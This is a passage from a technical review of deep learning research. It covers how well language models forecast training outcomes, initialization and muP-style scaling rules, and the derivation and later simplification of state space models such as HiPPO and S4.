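The model would answer 64% of the questions correctly without guessing and another 12% by luck. With ten options, its accuracy should fall to about 68%. On architecture questions alone, $a$ is about 0.42 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.07 for GPT-6 Astra.

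The formula fits well, but part of the fit is automatic because the curve includes the case of one option, where accuracy is always 100%. The formula also assumes that a model either identifies the right answer or guesses at random. With three options, a model that could only rule out one bad recipe would guess between the other two and score 50%. That gives an $a$ of 0.25, even though the model could never identify the right answer without guessing. It is therefore safer to treat $a$ as accuracy corrected for guessing.

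### Ten researchers and fifty questions

Ten machine learning researchers answered 50 of the questions. They averaged 51%, and the best scored 66%. On architecture questions, the best researcher scored 64% (the paper's summary gives 65%), higher than any model's score. Ren and colleagues conclude that models are sometimes worse than people at judging architectures.

The human sample is too small to support this. The 64% is 14 correct answers out of 22, and its 95% interval runs from 43% to 80%, which includes Claude Opus 5's 61%. The researcher was also chosen for having the top score. If all ten had the same long-run average of 51%, the top scorer would still typically get about 62% on 50 questions by luck. Two people tied for first place, and the breakdown covers only the one whose answers were fully recorded.

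Comparing the models with the average researcher avoids the problem of singling out the top scorer. The questions given to the researchers included a larger share about architecture, and with that mix the two leading models would have scored about 74%. The gap between that and the researchers' average of 51% is much harder to attribute to chance. It shows that the models are better at this particular test, which few researchers have any reason to practice.

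### Forecasting published research

In an earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which idea in each pair had won on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up earlier papers. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs had appeared after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. The system chose correctly 77% of the time.

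Twenty-five experts also judged 45 pairs about language processing, with five experts on each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The seven-pair difference suggests that the system predicts better than the experts, but it isn't firm evidence. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

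Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. This is hard to judge because they asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted an answer as wrong if the model's choice changed. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, point out that random guessing scores only 25% under this rule. However, a model whose choices were consistent but no more accurate than chance would still score 50%.

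The labels have a weakness too, because they record which idea won in a paper, and papers tend to compare a new method with its rivals under conditions that favor the new one. A forecaster could therefore do well by working out which idea the researchers were promoting. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, so a simple preference for novelty can't explain its score.

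### Is it alchemy?

Ren and colleagues argue that knowledge of how networks train is closer to alchemy than to a science. They say that models do better at mathematics when they think for longer, but on 50 of the paper's questions, more reasoning brought no consistent improvement and rarely changed the answers. Giving the models ten worked examples didn't help much either. Claude Opus 5 still scored 70%, and the scores of three other models changed by between −4 and +3 points.

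A list of 20 rules helped weaker models make better predictions. Claude Opus 5 wrote candidate rules while answering new questions, and each rule's score rose or fell depending on whether the answers based on it were right. With the 20 best rules in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 67.6%, but Claude Opus 5 showed no lasting improvement. The most used rule was about how far an optimizer moves the weights, and answers citing it were right 81% of the time. Rules about architecture were less reliable. For example, the rule that a single-layer Transformer beats a four-layer one at a simple next-token task when training is short was right 63% of the time.

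These rules already count against the comparison with alchemy, because the best of them is a calculation. Ren and colleagues also built a decision procedure from effective learning rates. It answered 78.2% of the questions correctly, more than any language model. That figure may be somewhat optimistic because they developed the procedure on the same benchmark, though they scored it on datasets left out of the fitting. The procedure mainly concerns step sizes, so it is better evidence of a structured theory for optimizers than for architectures.

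The inference from reasoning time is also weak because a model that can't apply the necessary theory may do no better with more time, even if that theory exists. And fifty questions are too few to detect a modest improvement. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) found one on a different test, in which models predicted how 269 proposed changes would affect scores on eight data science tasks. Raising Claude Opus 5.5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased the share of variation that its predictions explained ($R^2$) from 0.35 to 0.49. Two weaker models did not improve.

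Enough relevant examples can also help a great deal. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to rank untried changes to a small language model. Adding 320 records of earlier experiments on that model raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.62 to 0.90. More reasoning without the records raised it only from 0.61 to 0.65. Records from four other training setups also improved the rankings, which suggests that some of the knowledge in such records carries over to new conditions.

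The argument is still right that forecasting depends more on records of past experiments than on reasoning from principles. The knowledge is therefore empirical, like much of medicine, but not alchemy. It may also be hard to put into words. Wen and colleagues' GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy when trained on outcomes alone, but only 48% when also trained on its own explanations. Mule and colleagues got a small model to 71% with written reasoning and 77% without. Another of their models learned to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates. They note that researchers often find the explanation for a result only after seeing it, so a correct forecast can come with a poor reason.

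### When the dataset changes the winner

The best recipe can depend on the data. In one ArchitectureIQ example, changing the spirals from three turns to one makes a different recipe win. Ren and colleagues collected 52 such pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair offer the same three recipes, but the datasets and winners differ. Four models changed their answers on only 6% to 23% of the pairs, and their accuracy was 46% to 50%. Someone who ignored the dataset could score up to 50%. When the same recipe won on both datasets, the models were right 81% to 95% of the time.

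In a second set of 25 pairs, Claude Opus 5 never changed its answer. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, got both questions right in three pairs, about as many as expected from guessing. Ren and colleagues see this as a sign that the field lacks a theory of data.

The way a question presents the data may also affect accuracy. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, asked models to choose between two programs for the same data science task. Adding a written report on the dataset's properties raised accuracy from 56.7% with the code alone to 61.3%. A report on the wrong dataset gave 56.8%, so the improvement came from the report's content. ArchitectureIQ gives the formula or code that generates the data, and a model has to work out the data's properties itself. Adding a written description of the data to the 52 pairs would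 show whether the models fail at this step.

### From small tasks to real ones

ArchitectureIQ's networks are tiny. Most have hidden layers of 16 to 256 numbers, and the Transformers have at most four layers. The short training runs favor designs that learn quickly, which may not be the best ones after long training. Tests on such small networks may also miss a design's benefits. Residual connections, for example, clearly lowered the final error only in deeper networks.

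The rule for choosing questions also excludes close comparisons, which are common in real design work. A question about SwiGLU and GEGLU, which were nearly tied, would probably not have qualified. A score of 76% on clear-cut cases is therefore weak evidence of how often a model could pick the better of two good designs.

Studies of more realistic experiments have to deal with noise instead. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI research experiments from descriptions and earlier results. They repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each to estimate how much error even a perfect forecaster would make. The best models' error was about halfway between that minimum and the error from predicting that the last score would stay the same. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of a change correctly 82% of the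 time but consistently underestimated its size. In one case, it expected stronger regularization to harm a dog-breed classifier, but accuracy improved substantially.

Watching the start of a training run can make forecasting easier. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the first 20% of real runs. In one set of runs, a change to the code took effect only after that point, so the early curves could not show which run would win. Two models ordered all 36 pairs correctly from a description of the change, while picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. But no method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

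Forecasts can be useful well before they are reliable enough to replace experiments. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used forecasts to choose which experiments an automated research agent would run. The agent took about 15 hours to reach the performance it usually reached in 24.

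## Initialization and width scaling: where calculation comes before training

The most useful forecasting rule in ArchitectureIQ was a calculation of how far an optimizer moves the weights. Designers use similar calculations to choose the initial size of the weights and the learning rate of each layer, so they have a reason for these settings before they run an experiment.

### Keeping the signal the same size

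Training starts from random weights, and someone has to choose their typical size. Suppose that a layer has $n$ inputs and that its weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $v$. Each output is the sum $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and its mean square is

$$E[y^2] = n\,v\,E[x^2]$$

Since $y$ is as likely to be negative as positive, ReLU then halves the mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean squared signal by $\tfrac{1}{2}nv$.

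If $v = 1/n$, the factor is ½, and after 50 layers the mean square is smaller by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. If $v = 2/n$, the factor is 1 and the signal keeps its size at any depth. ReLU also halves the gradient's mean square, so the same rule applies in the backward pass, with $n$ as the number of outputs. mHC also relies on the principle that a product of many factors must stay near 1.

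Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, made this calculation for networks that are nearly linear at the start, such as those with tanh. Without ReLU, the mean square is not halved at each layer, so preserving the forward signal's scale requires a weight variance of $1/n_{\text{in}}$, and preserving the gradient's scale requires $1/n_{\text{out}}$. They proposed $2/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$ as a compromise. The usual recipe at the time gave a variance of $1/(3n)$, which cut the signal's mean square to a third at every layer.

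In tanh networks with five hidden layers, the new rule lowered the test error from 27.2% to 15.6% on artificial pictures of shapes and from 55.9% to 52.9% on CIFAR-10. It made little difference on handwritten digits. Glorot and Bengio pointed out that the calculation fails once training begins, because the weights then depend on the signals passing through them.

In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) added the factor of ½ for ReLU and arrived at a weight variance of $2/n$. Their formula also explained why the designers of VGG could not train their deeper networks when they gave all weights a standard deviation of 0.01. In one VGG network with ten convolutional layers, that standard deviation makes the gradient about 17,000 times smaller than the $2/n$ rule does.

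The factor of two between $1/n$ and $2/n$ made almost no difference in a 14-layer network, where the error on ImageNet was 33.9% with $1/n$ and 33.8% with $2/n$. At 22 layers, both networks trained, but the one with $2/n$ began to improve earlier. At 30 layers, only the network with $2/n$ trained, and the other learned nothing. The calculation shows that $1/n$ makes the typical signal about 2,000 times too small at 22 layers and 33,000 times too small at 30. Experiments were still needed to find where between those depths training fails.

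The 30-layer network trained, but its classification error was 38.6%, well above that of the 14-layer network. Later that year, the same researchers introduced residual connections to deal with this loss of accuracy.

### A plain network with 10,000 layers

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) asked whether very deep image classifiers need residual connections and batch normalization. They studied plain convolutional networks with tanh activations, using a theory that is exact for infinitely wide layers.

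The theory follows how similar signals are to one another, as well as how large they are. If the initial weights are too small, different signals become more alike at every layer and the gradient vanishes. If the weights are too large, similar signals drift apart and the gradient explodes. In both cases the similarity settles to a fixed value that reveals nothing about the input. If the distance from that value shrinks by a factor $\chi$ per layer, information survives for roughly

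$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln \chi}$$

layers. That is about 9 layers for $\chi = 0.9$ and 99 for $\chi = 0.99$. On the boundary between the two regimes, $\chi = 1$ and there is no limit.

This predicts, before any training, that a network will train only if its depth is not much greater than $\xi$. Lechao Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 600 layers on handwritten digits with many initial variances. The border between the networks that learned and those that didn't closely followed the curve $6\xi$. The theory predicted the shape of this curve but not the factor of 6.

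In much deeper networks, preserving the average size of the signal is not enough. A random layer can preserve the average while stretching the signal in some directions and shrinking it in others, and these distortions multiply from layer to layer. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because it leaves the length of every vector unchanged. In a test with 4,000 layers, ordinary random weights gave less than 60% accuracy at recognizing digits after about 60 passes through the data. Orthogonal weights with the same variance exceeded 60% after one pass and reached 95% after seven.

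With orthogonal weights, networks thousands of layers deep could fit all their CIFAR-10 training pictures, but the deeper ones did worse on the test pictures. The deepest was barely better than a fully connected network, whose design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbors. The theory suggested that this happened because a filter with equally large random weights at every position blends neighboring pixels, and after enough layers only patterns that are uniform across the image survive.

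To test this, Lechao Xiao and colleagues varied how much of a filter's initial variance lay at its center. They tried five versions, ranging from all the variance at the center to an even spread. The more evenly the variance was spread, the faster accuracy fell with depth. They then combined orthogonal weights with filters that start with nonzero values only at the center. A plain network of 10,000 layers initialized this way reached 99% accuracy classifying digits and 82% on CIFAR-10, and needed no more passes through the data than one of 1,250 layers.

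The 82% is modest, since the 110-layer residual network of 2015 reached about 93%. Shrinking the images early to save computation explains some of the gap, and a 50-layer plain network without this step reached 89.9%. But test accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers, even though much deeper networks trained easily. Lechao Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections and batch normalization probably do more than make training possible. Their comparison can't settle this because they used tanh and left out common training techniques, but it shows that making deeper networks trainable does not make the extra depth useful.

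### What happens after the first step

Initialization rules control the signal before training. They don't control how much a training step changes it, and in wide networks a step that suits one layer can be far too large or small for another. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, show this with a tiny network. It has one input $x$, $n$ hidden neurons without an activation function, and one output:

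$$f(x) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i u_i\Big)x$$

Under the standard rules, each $u_i$ has variance 1 and each $v_i$ has variance $1/n$, so the output starts at a reasonable size. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $v_i$ to $v_i + \eta\theta u_i$ and $u_i$ to $u_i + \eta\theta v_i$, where $\theta$ depends on the training example and the error. The sum in brackets becomes

$$\sum v_i u_i + \eta\theta\sum u_i^2 + \eta\theta\sum v_i^2 + \eta^2\theta^2\sum u_i v_i$$

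Since $\sum u_i^2$ is about $n$ and $\sum v_i^2$ is about 1, the change to the output weights $v_i$ contributes $\eta\theta n$, while the change to the input weights $u_i$ contributes only $\eta\theta$. With 1,000 neurons and $\eta = 1$, the output explodes. Setting $\eta = 1/1000$ prevents this, but the change to the input weights then contributes almost nothing, so no single learning rate works for both layers.

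To fix this, we can give the output weights a variance of $1/n^2$ and a learning rate of $1/n$, and the input weights a learning rate of $n$. Each layer then contributes about $\theta$, whatever the width. These settings are an example of maximal update parameterization, or muP, a set of scaling rules that let every layer learn as fast as it can without the signals exploding as the network gets wider.

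The exact rules depend on the optimizer. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and a hidden neuron adds up the effects of $n$ such changes. Because the changes depend on the neuron's inputs, they tend to push its output in the same direction. Their total effect grows in proportion to $n$, so the learning rate must fall as $1/n$. A token's embedding, the vector that first represents it, is looked up in a table rather than computed as a sum, so its learning rate can stay the same.

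| Part of a Transformer | Initial variance | Learning rate with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Constant | Constant |
| Hidden layers | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
| Output layer | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ |

The standard rules use $1/n$ for the output layer's initial variance and one learning rate for all layers. Under muP, widening a model from 256 to 4,096 divides the hidden layers' learning rate by 16 and the output layer's initial variance by 256, but does not change the embeddings' learning rate.

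muP also replaces the divisor $\sqrt{d}$ in attention with $d$, where $d$ is the length of a query. The original divisor assumes independent queries and keys, but training makes matching ones similar, so positive and negative products no longer cancel. If they average 0.5, the score is 32 for $d = 64$ and 128 for $d = 256$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ gives 4 and 8, which still grows with $d$, but dividing by $d$ gives 0.5 both times.

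### Tuning a small model for a large one

If every layer learns at the same rate at any width, the best learning rate for a narrow model should also suit a wide one. This matters because trying many settings on a large model takes too much compute. In a plain network trained on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192 under the standard rules but stayed nearly the same under muP.

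The cleanest comparison in "Tensor Programs V" tuned a small translation model in two ways, using the same amount of computation for each. This was enough to try five settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. Yang and colleagues repeated each search 25 times. The median score was 35.33 BLEU when they tuned the narrow model and copied its settings to the full one using muP, and 35.00 when they tuned the full model directly. The larger benefit was reliability, since a quarter of the direct searches scored 33.62 or less, while the same cutoff for the muP searches was 35.27. Training failed when they copied settings from the narrow model under the standard rules.

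They then tuned a model with 13 million parameters and copied its settings to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the new settings lowered the test loss from 1.731 to 1.683. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, they tuned a model with 40 million, using 7% of the compute of the main training run. The validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 with the original settings. This second result is less certain because the comparison model mistakenly used a different form of attention and was trained with lower numerical precision.

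Some settings do not transfer. Yang and colleagues did not expect muP to predict the right amount of dropout or weight decay, because that depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The method still spread widely. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that use variants of muP. It adds that Meta used an internal technique named MetaP for Llama 4, and that the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used muP.

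### Why transfer works at ordinary widths

The theory behind muP describes the limit of infinite width. It implies that the best settings eventually stop changing as a network gets wider, but it doesn't predict the width at which this happens. Transferring settings from a small model to a large one is useful only if the small model is wide enough for its best settings to have settled, yet narrow enough that a wider model still has a lower loss. Yang and colleagues found such widths in practice but said that they could not explain why they exist.

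Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that in networks without activation functions, the best learning rate approaches a fixed, nonzero value as the width $n$ grows. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, point out that this doesn't guarantee transfer is worthwhile, because convergence could be very slow. The loss curve is bowl-shaped near the best learning rate, so missing the best value by $b$ raises the loss roughly in proportion to $b^2$. If the best setting's distance from its limit shrinks as $n^{-\beta}$ and the loss's distance from its limit shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$, then tuning a small model beats tuning the large one directly only when $2\beta > \alpha$.

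muP does not guarantee this. Ghosh and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which the best learning rate seemed settled as the network widened, then shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192. They suggest that transfer usually works in language models because a few directions of weight change produce most of the fall in the loss. These directions behave almost identically at every width and largely determine the best learning rate. The many remaining directions make wider models better but hardly affect the best setting. Measurements on Transformers similar to Llama fit this account, although it remains a conjecture.

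muP's $1/n$ rule for hidden layers assumes that weight changes stay much better aligned with a layer's inputs than the weights themselves are, by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{n}$. When Kosson and colleagues tested this in Llama-style models, it held only briefly at the start of training. The factor then fell to about 1 at every width, so wide and narrow layers should change by the same proportion at each step. muP's lower learning rate for wide layers would make them change too little.

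Weight decay corrects this. Once it balances the weight growth caused by gradient updates under AdamW, the weights' proportional change per step is about $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Many designers raise $\lambda$ by the factor by which muP lowers $\eta$. This keeps the product constant and so cancels muP's rule later in training. In experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, learning rates transferred well with this adjustment and poorly without it. Kosson and colleagues conclude that muP's lower learning rate acts mainly as a warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start. They tested this by replacing most of muP's scaling with a stronger explicit warmup, and kept most of the benefit.

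Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, found a different reason for muP's advantage, its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. They identified four differences between muP and the standard rules and trained GPT-style models with all 16 combinations, at widths from 128 to 2,048. Raising the embedding learning rate was enough to make the standard model match muP, and lowering it in muP made training unstable. The initial variance of the output layer hardly mattered.

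Their standard model already reduced every learning rate in proportion to width, so the experiment is not evidence against muP's rule for hidden layers. It shows that the same reduction harms the embeddings, as the table of rules implies. The test of the attention divisor is harder to interpret because queries had 64 entries at every width. Changing $\sqrt{d}$ to $d$ therefore only made all scores eight times smaller, whereas the argument for the change is about what happens when $d$ grows.

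The two studies disagree about weight decay. In their most stable models, Kalra and Barkeshli got reliable transfer without weight decay, and they found that adding it made transfer less robust when the amount of data grew with the model. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences may be noise. Both studies still suggest that muP's practical success depends on fewer of its rules than the derivation implies, and that it works partly for other reasons. For more complicated optimizers, the infinite-width calculation can also give the wrong scaling at realistic widths, according to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025).

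### Adding layers

Depth needs its own rule. In a residual network with $L$ blocks, one can shrink each block's correction by a power of the depth:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-\alpha} F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

*MuCon* (2026) argues that the smallest safe exponent is ½. If the corrections are independent and of similar size before training, each adds about $L^{-2\alpha}$ to the variance of the running sum, so all $L$ of them add about $L^{1-2\alpha}$. This total stays bounded as $L$ grows only if $\alpha$ is at least ½.

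Greg Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 that an exponent of ½ works best and that no exponent allows true transfer across depth. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Don't be lazy*, favoring $\alpha = 1$, which they named CompleteP. In short training runs, it was the only rule they tested that kept the best learning rate stable from 2 to 128 layers. In longer runs, the learning rate mattered much less, but CompleteP still had the lowest loss. Compared with muP, it used 11.8% less computation for 1.9-billion-parameter models with the best shape, and 34.4% less for a 179-layer model of about the same size.

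In their explanation, when $\alpha = ½$, the learning rate inside the blocks must fall as $1/\sqrt{L}$ to keep the total change from growing with depth. Going from 2 layers to 128 therefore makes each weight change eight times smaller. If a block multiplies its input by two matrices, the effect of changing either one falls eightfold, but the additional effect of changing both together falls 64-fold. In very deep networks this joint effect disappears, and each block learns almost as if its output were a linear function of its weights. Dey and colleagues call this lazy learning. With $\alpha = 1$, the learning rate can stay constant and the joint effect remains.

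*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) uses this argument to explain the disagreement. An exponent of ½ suits blocks with a single matrix, while blocks with two or more, including those in Transformers, need an exponent of 1. In GPT-2-style models, the best learning rate stayed the same across depths under CompleteP's rule but changed with depth under the other. But the result may depend on the optimizer. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) reports that with its optimizer, the best learning rate stayed the same whichever residual scaling the models used.

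### The structure comes first

Simon and colleagues cite theories of hyperparameters such as muP as evidence that a science of deep learning is emerging. But all of these calculations start from an architecture someone has already chosen. The 2 in $2/n$ comes from ReLU, and the depth exponent depends on how many matrices a block contains.

"Delving Deep into Rectifiers" uses both calculation and trial and error. Besides the initialization rule, He and colleagues proposed an activation function that multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope $a$ instead of setting them to zero. Their derivation also covers this function, giving an initial variance of $2/((1+a^2)n)$, or about $1.88/n$ at their starting slope of 0.25. The formula gives a suitable initial variance for either function but no reason to prefer one, so they chose by training both. The learned slope lowered the error of the 14-layer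 network from 33.8% to 32.6%.

Scaling rules can still affect which structure performs best in a comparison. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the best width for language models was about 100 times the number of layers, and many developers have kept to that ratio. Their study used the standard rules, which put deeper models at a disadvantage. Using CompleteP, Dey and colleagues found that the best ratio was below about 60 at the sizes they tested and that even a ratio of 10 was nearly as good. Their data and training lengths also differed from Kaplan's, which may account for some of the change. Both groups found the best ratio by training models of many shapes.

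## State space models: a derived design that was later simplified

Initialization rules calculate suitable numbers for a given structure, but in state space models, part of the structure itself was derived mathematically. In 2020, researchers derived a matrix from a mathematical problem about memory, and networks built around it did far better on very long sequences than any earlier model. Later designers removed parts of the derived design one by one, which shows fairly well which parts mattered.

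A state space model reads a signal $u$ and keeps a hidden state $x$, a list of $N$ numbers that changes by a linear rule:

$$x' = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

The matrix $A$ determines how the state changes by itself, $B$ how the input enters it, and $C$ how the model reads the output $y$ from it. For a sequence of pixels or tokens, the model moves in steps of size $\Delta$:

$$x_k = \bar A x_{k-1} + \bar B u_k$$

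where $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ follow from $A$, $B$ and $\Delta$. Because everything is linear, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, with weights $C\bar B$, $C\bar A\bar B$, $C\bar A^2\bar B$ and so on. The computer can therefore process a whole training sequence at once as one long convolution, then generate new output one step at a time from a state of fixed size. Attention has to store something for every earlier token.

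The powers of $\bar A$ cause the difficulty. As in a very deep network, a product of many factors vanishes or explodes unless each factor stays close to 1.

### The best running summary of a signal

*HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) treats memory as an approximation problem. At every moment, the state should hold the coefficients of the polynomial that best fits the whole signal so far.

With two coefficients, the polynomial is a straight line. Let $f$ be the signal, $t$ the current time and $s$ the position within the past, running from 0 at the start to 1 now. The line is

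$$c_0 + c_1\sqrt3\,(2s-1)$$

where $c_0$ is the average of the signal so far and $c_1$ measures its trend. Differentiating the formulas for the best coefficients gives

$$c_0' = \frac{f - c_0}{t}, \qquad c_1' = \frac{\sqrt3 f - \sqrt3 c_0 - 2c_1}{t}$$

The rules no longer contain the past signal, so the model can update its summary from the current input and the two numbers it already has. Suppose the signal rises steadily from 0 and has reached 6 at time 6. Then $c_0 = 3$ and $c_1 = \sqrt3$, and the line is $3 + 3(2s-1) = 6s$, which matches the signal exactly. The first rule gives $c_0' = (6-3)/6 = 0.5$, which is correct because the average of such a signal grows half as fast as the signal.

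In matrix form, this is $c' = -\tfrac1t Ac + \tfrac1t Bf$ with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ \sqrt3 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ \sqrt3\end{pmatrix}$$

With more coefficients, the diagonal of $A$ continues $1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and the entries below it follow a similar formula with square roots. These numbers were derived without tuning, but they depend on a human choice about how to weight the past. Weighting the whole past equally gives this matrix, and other weightings give other matrices. With an exponentially fading past and a single coefficient, the update becomes $c \leftarrow (1-\Delta)c + \Delta f$. If $\Delta$ depends on the input, this is the gated update that recurrent networks had used since the 1990s.

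### What the matrix did in S4

Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, built this matrix into a deep network named S4. In an earlier version, replacing a random $A$ with the HiPPO matrix had raised accuracy from 60% to 98% on handwritten digits that the network reads one pixel at a time. That version needed far too much memory, and most of the work in S4 went into computing the same thing up to 30 times faster with 400 times less memory.

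They then compared starting matrices on CIFAR-10 pictures, again read pixel by pixel. When the network could train $A$, every version fitted the training pictures perfectly, yet accuracy on held-out pictures differed by more than 15 percentage points, with HiPPO ahead. The starting matrix therefore affected how well the network's learned solution worked on new pictures. The comparison somewhat favored HiPPO, though, because the alternatives were plain random matrices, scaled down until they stopped producing numerical errors. Random matrices designed to retain earlier inputs would have been a harder test.

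S4 became famous for its results on the Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with sequences of 1,000 to 16,000 steps. The tasks include evaluating nested lists of operations, classifying film reviews given as sequences of characters and, in Path-X, deciding whether a path connects two markers in a picture of 16,384 pixels. S4 averaged 80.5% accuracy, while none of the Transformer variants in the comparison reached 60%. It scored 88% on Path-X, where every earlier model had done no better than chance.

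### The missing factor

S4 departed from the 2020 derivation. The derived rule divides by $t$, so the state changes more slowly as the past gets longer. A convolution needs a rule that stays the same at every step, so S4 dropped the factor $1/t$. Without it, the state no longer holds the best polynomial fit to the whole past. In *How to Train Your HiPPO*, Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022) conceded that S4's use of the matrix had lacked a mathematical interpretation and that its success was unexplained.

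They found an interpretation after the fact. In the two-coefficient example, removing $1/t$ leaves $c_0' = f - c_0$, which makes $c_0$ an average in which older inputs count exponentially less. They proved that the full matrix behaves similarly. It still computes a best fit to the past, but it gives older inputs less weight and uses polynomials stretched along the time axis. Under this interpretation, a model with step size $\Delta$ looks back roughly $1/\Delta$ steps.

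This explanation came after the fact, but it yielded numerical predictions. In one test, models had to output the input from exactly 1,000 steps earlier. For a variant based on sine and cosine waves, the theory gives a memory window of $2/\Delta$ steps, where $\Delta$ is the step size, so the best step size for this test is 0.002. In the table, a model that guesses has an error of about 0.43.

| Step size $\Delta$ | Window in steps | Error, $A$ and $B$ fixed | Error, $A$ and $B$ trained |
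|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4,000 | 0.289 | 0.283 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| 0.002 | 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| 0.004 | 500 | 0.423 | 0.126 |
| 0.008 | 250 | 0.433 | 0.293 |

With fixed matrices, the model fails almost completely when the window is shorter than the delay, as the theory requires. The theory also implied that the wave-based variant would fail on Path-X, where the relevant pixels can be very far apart, and it did. With the original matrix and step sizes suited to the length of the task, accuracy rose to 96% on Path-X and 86.1% on average.

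Few explanations of network components have passed tests this specific. But the delay task measures exact memory, which is what the theory is about, so success on it doesn't show that classifying film reviews depends on a polynomial summary of their letters.

### Keeping only the diagonal

If $A$ is diagonal, each number in the state is updated independently of the others, which makes the computation very simple. In exact arithmetic, almost any matrix can be converted to diagonal form, but for the HiPPO matrix the conversion produces numbers that grow exponentially with $N$, reaching about $10^{25}$ for $N = 64$. S4 avoided this by splitting the matrix into a part that can be diagonalized accurately and a low-rank correction.

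Gupta, Gu and Berant (2022), in *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces*, removed the correction. Their model averaged 81.9% on the Long Range Arena, against 80.2% for S4 in their own runs. Nearly all of the difference came from one text task, and they attribute the gain there to a higher learning rate for $\Delta$. S4's score on that task later rose by about as much, so tuning may also explain part of S4's improvement to an average of 86.1%.

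The starting values still mattered. With random ones, accuracy on images fell from 85.7% to 72.1%, and the model could not learn Path-X. But on four of the other five tasks, the random version beat every other type of model in the comparison, and on the fifth it came within 0.3 points of the best. Gupta and colleagues also cut the model's memory to 128 steps per layer, which lowered image accuracy only to 83.8%, compared with 47.4% for the best Transformer variant. Long memory was the purpose of the derivation, but it therefore can't be why state space models did so well on images.

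Why was it safe to delete the correction? Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, proved that as the state grows, the shortened matrix produces the same behavior as the full one, a peculiarity of this matrix that does not hold in general. They then replaced it with a formula that fits on one line:

$$A_n = -\tfrac12 + i\pi n$$

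These are complex numbers. The real part makes the $n$-th entry of the state fade, and the imaginary part makes it oscillate, so each entry records how strongly one frequency was present in the recent input. To test how exact the formula had to be, they trained small networks with altered versions of it on images and raw recordings of spoken words.

| Starting values | Pictures | Speech |
|---|---|---|
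| The formula | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Random frequencies in the same range | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Random frequencies and fading rates | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| All frequencies 100 times higher | 77.2% | 86.6% |
| All frequencies 100 times lower | 77.9% | 88.7% |

The range of the frequencies mattered more than their exact values on pictures, though speech was more sensitive to randomness. Another version used only real numbers, $A_n = -(n+1)$, which are the eigenvalues of the original HiPPO matrix (−1, −2, −3 and so on). It scored 5 points lower on pictures and 10 points lower on speech than a closely related complex formula. Evidently, the eigenvalues alone do not explain why the matrix was useful.

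### Starting from an ordinary recurrent network

By this point the polynomials were used only to find good fading rates and frequencies. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, tried to do without them. They started from a standard recurrent layer and changed one thing at a time, with no differential equation and no HiPPO matrix.

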